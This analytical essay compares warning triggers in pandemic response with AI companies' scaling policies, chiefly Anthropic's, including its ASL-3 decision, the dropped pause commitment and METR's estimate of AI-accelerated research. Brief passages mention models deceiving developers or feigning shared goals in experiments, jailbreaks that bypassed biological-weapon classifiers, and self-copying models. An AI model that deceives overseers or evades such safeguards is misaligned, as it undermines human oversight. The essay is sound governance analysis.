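In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had a trigger for influenza that gave early warning of the wrong thing, how far a new virus had spread rather than how sick it made people. The trigger was a scale of six phases. Phase 5 meant that a new virus was spreading steadily between people in two countries in the same WHO region, and Phase 6, a pandemic, meant that it was doing so in another region too.

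WHO and national governments had spent years planning for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The virus that emerged in April 2009 was H1N1, which spread to several countries within days, and most people who caught it didn't need hospital care. WHO declared Phase 6 on June 11. Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at Phase 6, so the declaration committed them to buying vaccine for a disease that turned out much milder than they had feared.

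Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some said it had rushed the declaration to enrich vaccine makers. A committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, investigated and found no evidence of commercial influence. Its report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), concluded that WHO had delayed Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions.

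The committee considered the charge of overreaction in light of what people knew at the time. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those 58 died. Many were young. In August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, about five times the toll researchers later estimated. Governments had to order vaccine months before anyone could be confident that the virus was mild.

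This defends the people who made the decisions well, but it is a weaker defense of the trigger. The committee criticized WHO for having no consistent measure of severity, though it accepted that severity is hard to assess, and it called the phases needlessly complex because there were more stages than distinct responses. WHO had also confused the public about what Phase 6 meant. One of its web pages described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which was never part of the formal definition. WHO also changed some of its online documents without explanation, which looked to people who suspected a plot as if it was making it easier to declare a pandemic.

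WHO also has an alarm that relies on judgment. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after hearing from an expert committee. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries by spreading, and be one that may require a coordinated response. The regulations set no minimum number of cases or deaths.

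WHO's committee on the new coronavirus met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. It met again a week later, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one on January 30. At that point WHO knew of fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China, so a trigger that depended on deaths in other countries would not have been met. The World Bank's insurance conditions were not met for another 11 weeks.

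Even so, an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It was more critical of the many governments that waited through February and acted only in March, when hospitals were filling up and WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic. WHO's judgment had been much faster than the insurance trigger, but its declaration released no large fund and did not require any government to act.

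Countries amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for all except those that had rejected them, such as the United States. The amendments add a higher level of alert for communicable diseases, called a "pandemic emergency". Wide spread is still one of the conditions, but the disease must also be overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require faster and broader international action. This definition covers severity, which the 2009 phases left out, and lets WHO act on a risk before the damage is visible. The definition, which no pandemic has yet tested, sets no numerical thresholds, so the director-general still has to judge whether a disease meets it.

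### What separated the triggers that helped from those that failed?

| Trigger | What it measured | Timing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank capital rules | Capital | Late, after loans had gone bad | Regulators had to restrict or close the bank |
| Pandemic insurance | Deaths, spread and growth | Late, after the disease had crossed borders | Automatic payment |
| Flood cash in Bangladesh | Forecast water level | Early, before the local peak | Payment from money already set aside |
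| WHO influenza phases | Geographic spread | Early, but silent on severity | Each government decided, though some vaccine contracts took effect |

An automatic response was a great advantage when the indicator came early, but it did not make up for a late one. The pandemic insurance paid without anyone having to argue for it, but too late to help with containment. WFP had its money and payment system ready when the forecast came, while bank examiners with comparable warning still had to persuade somebody to confront a bank.

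AI companies can get early indicators of some dangers. They can test a model before releasing it, as WFP could read a forecast before the flood, and they release models often enough to practice their response. But a test just before release comes late if staff have already been using the model internally for months, and some measures of AI progress may lag, as bank capital did.

The cost of responding looks more like that in banking, because postponing a release is expensive. Preparation costs much less. A company could copy WFP's readiness trigger by setting a lower threshold at which it starts building safeguards and hires outside testers but doesn't yet delay the release. A false alarm at that stage would waste some work, but most of the safeguards would be useful for a later model.

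AI tests are also easier to influence than a river forecast, which no family on the Jamuna could alter. In that respect they are more like bank capital, because a bank has some influence over when it recognizes a loss.

Forecasters on the Jamuna River had decades of measurements, and GAO could check its indicators against hundreds of failed banks. Fineberg's committee thought four influenza pandemics were too few to reveal a pattern. AI companies have no such record, so they can't yet tell which of their tests would give early warning, as bad loans did of bank failure, and which would lag, as capital did.

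## Why did AI companies adopt capability triggers, and why did Anthropic loosen its own?

AI companies wrote their first triggers in 2023 for models that didn't exist yet. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had developed the idea with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They called a company's written set of if-then commitments a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic published the first one. Karnofsky later joined the company and led the rewrite that removed its promise to pause.

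### What the first triggers were for

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls hoping that the policies would lead companies to build safeguards sooner, because missing a published standard would embarrass them. He also hoped that lawmakers would find it easier to require something companies already did, and that tests tied to particular dangers would bring people closer to agreement about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal.

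METR's 2023 proposal included an escape clause that let a company continue if the risks from its rivals' work were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't know what models several generations away would need. It promised to pause training or delay release if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that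 it had also hoped that when a model reached a capability threshold, the company could take the evidence to governments and competitors and urge them to act too.

OpenAI published a draft framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework defining the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. By early 2026, 12 companies had such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research group GovAI.

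If-then commitments appealed to people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who thought current models were harmless could still agree that a future model able to help build a weapon would need better safeguards. The commitments also required little of companies at first, because the demanding part came later. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment included delaying development or deployment "if needed", and companies could sign up without knowing how soon that might be.

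### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks in 2025. Their thresholds differ, but each company still judges its own models, and neither promises to keep all its safeguards regardless of what rivals do.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more exploratory approach to models that might escape control |
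| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| If rivals do less | May lower its safeguards under stated conditions, but must announce it and stay more protective than the rival | May not adopt some safeguards unless other companies do the same |

OpenAI starts from a full set of safeguards and names the conditions for reducing them. From the start, Google DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic's policy was originally closer to OpenAI's, but it moved toward Google DeepMind's in 2026.

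### The ASL-3 decision

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests it had specified in advance. Instead, its staff would have to make the case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or set off a response too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

This made the trigger less precise, but it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release a model. The night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove the danger. The burden of proof decided the outcome in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low, so it activated ASL-3, even though it hadn't shown that the risk was high.

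The main new safeguards were classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. According to Karnofsky, they required work from many teams. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure that partners offering the model ran the same checks. To make the model's weights harder to steal, Anthropic also limited how quickly data could leave the systems holding them.

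Anthropic says it managed all this at a reasonable cost. It also published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Publishing the report made people hesitate to weaken safeguards, though they were still allowed to.

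But Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days before it activated ASL-3. The old text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from many users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. That may be right, but changing a requirement just before it applies makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company met its standard or adjusted the standard to fit what it had built.

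### Why more testing didn't settle the question

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests the company can run quickly, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions well may not be much help to a novice handling cells and chemicals, so passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either, which leaves the models in the zone of ambiguity. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but in February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, it said the results were still ambiguous.

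A trial published that month shows why such studies can be inconclusive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of tasks. But fewer than one in ten in either group completed the set, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and companies had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared. Anthropic says its own studies have the same problem.

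The uncertainty led to caution within Anthropic, since staff had to show that a model was safe. But it also undermined the plan to use thresholds as evidence, because a company that isn't sure its model is dangerous will struggle to convince a government to restrict the whole industry.

Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade the world to act. In the earlier example of a $10 million delay and a $1 billion harm, the company should delay once the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent, but a skeptical legislator may want a probability above 50 percent. Models could remain between those two points for years, and a company that announced a threshold at 1 percent would seem to be raising a false alarm.

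### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Among its reasons for the rewrite were the zone of ambiguity and a political climate hostile to regulation. It also thought that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards needed for more capable models. For example, the research organization RAND says it is "currently not possible" to achieve SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but said that would defeat their purpose.

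The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful will set the pace of development. Version 3.0 of the policy therefore dropped the pause commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry.

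Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a well-funded team couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require SL4, the security level just below SL5. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of requests, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with officials.

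Williams and Freund found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place. But they noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned hacking, which the company had been assessing without setting a threshold. Anthropic still had no threshold for hacking when Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack that April.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with risk reports and a safety roadmap. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that covers its released models and its most dangerous internal ones and explains why it thinks their benefits justify their risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report.

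The roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic can change. One goal in February 2026 was to build an internal method for bypassing its biological and chemical weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The company had said it was only moderately confident of succeeding, so a goal can still lead to difficult work when there is no penalty for missing it. However, Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

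Goals can also become easier to meet without attracting much notice. Anthropic had planned to update Claude's public constitution, which describes how its models should behave, within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July 2026, it reworded the goal so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called this a clarification, but the change will usually give the company more time to publish.

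### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was still the latest version on the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2. Its Appendix A contains the only promises that could still require a delay because of a model's abilities. They apply in these situations:

| What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or is about to develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer has a significant lead |
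| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

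A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met that threshold because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company had said a day earlier that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. So it isn't clear that any existing model counts, though the first promise also covers a model that Anthropic is about to develop.

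None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful.

The burden of proof has also shifted. Uncertainty about a model led to stronger safeguards under ASL-3, but uncertainty about competitors now means that no promise in Appendix A clearly applies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to resolve that uncertainty. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to its discretion.

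Karnofsky calls the appendix a signal of the company's intentions, and thinks that solving the coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism. He rejected a stronger promise, to pause unless there was evidence that competitors were taking certain precautions, because it could force the company to take a very damaging step that nobody thought was a good idea.

### Karnofsky's case for loosening the policy

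Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full time. He wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", and doesn't think stricter promises are always safer. He expects burdensome rules with small benefits to provoke a backlash and encourage people to follow the letter of a requirement instead of its purpose.

His best example of a trigger working is the resistance of Anthropic's models to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes the company would not have achieved this without something very much like its scaling policy. The work depended on teams with different bosses and priorities, and a published requirement gave them a common goal. But he is unsure the result was worth the effort.

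Karnofsky thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed. Anthropic put more people and effort into security, but much of the effort went into protecting model weights. He worries that this work took the place of many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

The thresholds above ASL-3 were a bigger problem. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company would reach them within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state hackers once it did. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. The requirement no longer gave staff a useful target. They could gamble on long-shot projects, or make small improvements and hope that Anthropic didn't reach the thresholds soon.

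It also put pressure on the people who judged the models. Declaring that a model had reached one of these thresholds could greatly harm the company and, in Karnofsky's view, bring little public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure before that happened.

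This is the strongest part of Karnofsky's case because it identifies a weakness in the idea that commitments protect people from temptation. Someone still has to declare that the condition has been met, and if the response is painful enough, they will be tempted to avoid declaring it, much as a weak bank is tempted to put off recognizing its losses. Karnofsky is only one insider, defending a change he led, but he had little reason to invent a pressure that reflects badly on his employer.

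The same argument could instead support having someone outside the company declare when a model reaches a threshold. Karnofsky favors outside review of risk reports, but he calls it high-stakes and experimental. An unreasonable reviewer could damage Anthropic publicly, and the company couldn't easily defend itself without revealing secrets. He also says qualified reviewers without ties to the company are hard to find. These are reasons to develop outside review gradually, but they don't show that weakening the response was the only way to relieve the pressure.

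Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its escape clause, but decided against it for two reasons. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, and other companies would have learned from a last-minute exit that such promises can be dropped once they become inconvenient. He also doubts that a pause by one company would serve as a warning. In the current climate, he expects it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone can define them in advance.

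### The critics' case

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that almost nobody wants Anthropic to make a senseless pause just because it promised one, and he praises the company for admitting the change early. But he objects that people relied on the promise. Some decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it based on what its staff said, and he thinks the company should lose trust even if it was right to change course.

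The record supports him on what people were told. In one online exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses.

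Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Habryka replies with the example of a website that tells a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. The user would not be satisfied to hear that the earlier statement was accurate under the old policy.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy allowed some loosening, but the company later went further than they permitted. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz points out that even this broader clause only allowed Anthropic to follow a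 rival in passing a threshold without such protection, whereas version 3.0 allows it to do so first.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. His own record is more consistent, since he was already recommending escape clauses in 2024. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said that the original text and many statements by staff had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were, which he called "pretty poor judgement".

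Critics also asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time. Karnofsky replied that the policy was not easy to change, since this revision had taken a year of hard work. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad. But that presumption was much of what kept the company to its promise. As Mowshowitz says, the penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment is that people get angry. Karnofsky treats that anger as another reason to make fewer commitments.

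Habryka disputes the success story too. He estimated that anyone serious could jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours, which wouldn't be enough to stop someone planning a biological attack. Other commenters on LessWrong objected that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the new safeguards weren't meant to cover. A member of the team behind the example then said they had since bypassed the biological safeguards as well, in roughly 40 person-hours, and that Anthropic had fixed the weakness. The trigger clearly led Anthropic to build safeguards, but needing 40 hours to bypass them would do little to deter a determined group unless the company noticed its repeated attempts.

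He objects more broadly that if-then commitments absorbed people and money that could have gone into campaigning for immediate limits on AI development. Karnofsky replies that politicians were even less willing to support such limits, while testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards has become practice at companies and part of some laws. Neither can show what would have happened if the AI safety community had chosen differently.

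METR's policy director, Chris Painter, worried about losing the thresholds themselves. In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, he had said that people often describe the purpose of tests for dangerous abilities as triggering security requirements. After version 3.0 came out, he welcomed its emphasis on open risk reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

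Williams and Freund were initially negative, particularly about the loss of the pause commitment, but became more favorable. They thought openly dropping the promise was better than pausing and falling behind, and better than keeping the promise and using its escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk. But they also suggested commitments that would have bound Anthropic without requiring it to pause, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level.

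Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. In late 2026 the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay may not meet Mowshowitz's condition, but it shows that a company can slow down at some cost after dropping its pause commitment.

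### Have companies already passed the point where they should have paused?

Some critics apply if-then commitments retroactively. They argue that a list of triggers written in 2020 would probably have included an AI model deceiving its developers or pretending to share their goals. Models have since done both in experiments, and companies have carried on. The critics conclude that companies should act as though they had made those commitments, and pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are necessary.

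The exercise helps counter the normalization of deviance because it compares a new model with an old standard instead of with last year's model. But anyone writing the list now knows what has happened and can choose the items accordingly. Nobody had to defend those triggers in 2020 or consider the consequences of a false alarm. Someone in 2020 might also have assumed that a model able to deceive people would be far more dangerous in other ways than the models that have since deceived people. Also, if a pause lasts until researchers agree, it might never end.

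It is fairer to use promises that Anthropic really made. The changelog in version 3.4 and the policy updates from Anthropic (2026) show what became of several of them:

| Earlier requirement | What Anthropic did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive on its own | Replaced them with more testing and faster preparation | October 2024 |
| Full tests every three months | Extended the interval to six months, after finishing one round three days late | October 2024 |
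| Tests for the next safety level defined before models reached the current one | Dropped the requirement | March 2025, two months before ASL-3 |
| A written case that risks were under control once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Removed the threshold | February 2026 |

Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are persuasive. For instance, the company concluded that the level of self-copying ability it had first considered didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. It also added thresholds, including one in 2024 for AI research and one in 2025 for state weapons programs.

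The removal of the entry-level researcher threshold looks the most suspicious. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. However, if a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case about the risks, not to pause, and it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

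The record shows that Anthropic relaxed several requirements before they could cause it much trouble, but not that it found a model over a line that required a pause and continued anyway. It may have relaxed them because staff learned more as the models improved, or because the requirements were about to become hard to meet. The timing fits both explanations. Karnofsky started working on the rewrite a year before the Opus 4.6 decision, which suggests that he wasn't reacting to that model, but one of his reasons was that Anthropic might soon reach thresholds whose requirements it had no realistic way to meet.

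## What happened when Anthropic's AI-research threshold was met?

When Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold in February 2026, it kept a higher one for AI that could automate research or greatly speed it up. AI systems that help build their successors could make every other danger the policy covers arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare. On November 10, the company disclosed that it had met this threshold. The preceding events are unusually well documented because METR had spent much of the autumn studying Anthropic's internal data and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

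### What counts as doubling

Version 3.4 of the policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall abilities. Anthropic compares that rate with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and progress must be likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

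Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

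Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments).

A company needs nine times as much labor to triple that rate without extra computing power. Doubling labor raises the rate by a factor of about 1.4, which in Anthropic's example would speed up overall progress by only about 21 percent. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much labor at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because researchers use up the easier ideas. Cotra calls these figures very uncertain.

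A company could therefore more than double its productivity long before it reached the threshold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, noted in July that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

Anthropic revised the acceleration test in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision covered the case where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are running out. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because it wanted to detect the start of self-reinforcing progress. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

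### The first two risk reports

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. In May, METR criticized the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

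METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research. It recommended that Anthropic look for more leading indicators of AI progress.

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) on the 14th, covering its models as of July 15. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

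In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain below a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2 and that it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

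Because Anthropic judged that no model had crossed the threshold, the policy didn't require an outside review. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee the company could have demanded one but hadn't. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a larger study that Anthropic had agreed to.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the models posed little risk of catastrophe in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then.

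Press accounts of this review often mention the number 1.97. Zinner and Brinsa both report that METR calculated it from figures in Anthropic's private report. Brinsa specifies that it came from one leading indicator, so it is not METR's estimate of the overall acceleration. METR complained that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so we can't tell from the number whether the models had crossed it.

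### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published its larger study the same day. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and the dates when most employees first got access to each model. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

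Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is a composite score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The results depend heavily on how METR analyzed them:

| Basis for the estimate | Acceleration | Range |
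|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other companies' models | 1.4 times | – |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. The acceleration might be smaller when measured against the policy's baseline, which is the fastest progress Anthropic has sustained without much help from AI.

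METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That could still satisfy the policy, which requires automation to account for only a substantial part of the doubling.

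Staff reported a much larger speedup in their own work. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave the polls little weight. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, noticed that this estimate was close to the tenfold increase in labor required under the simple model, and read the study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

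Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify. METR said readers would have to depend on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

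Public model releases wouldn't have revealed the trend either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. Mowshowitz also notes that the figures in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had been moving in the same direction, from at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for a Haiku model.

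### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. Anthropic then amended it twice in about two weeks. Zinner compared what the company told investors in each version, and in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
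| October 26 | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the past it had noticed an acceleration only afterward. |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". |

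The statements of November 9 and 10 address different questions, though they look contradictory. The system card concerns one model, which Anthropic said was not close to replacing its research staff. The filing concerns the company's rate of progress, including progress it expected from models it hadn't released or perhaps even built. Similarly, the World Food Programme paid families in Bangladesh because a flood was forecast, while the river was still below the predicted level.

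Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings before publication, so it had probably seen them before it made its determination. But the filings don't attribute the determination to METR. Anthropic also didn't identify the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share.

### What the policy required

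Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow anything. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this level:

- Finish ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers.
- Record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems.
- Test Claude's behavior systematically, including by examining its internal workings.
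- Get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty program.
- Publish its progress in risk reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

The first four come from the safety roadmap, whose goals Anthropic can change, and it had already met the one on jailbreaks in October. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them alone. They include a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that even the company's chief executive couldn't get around.

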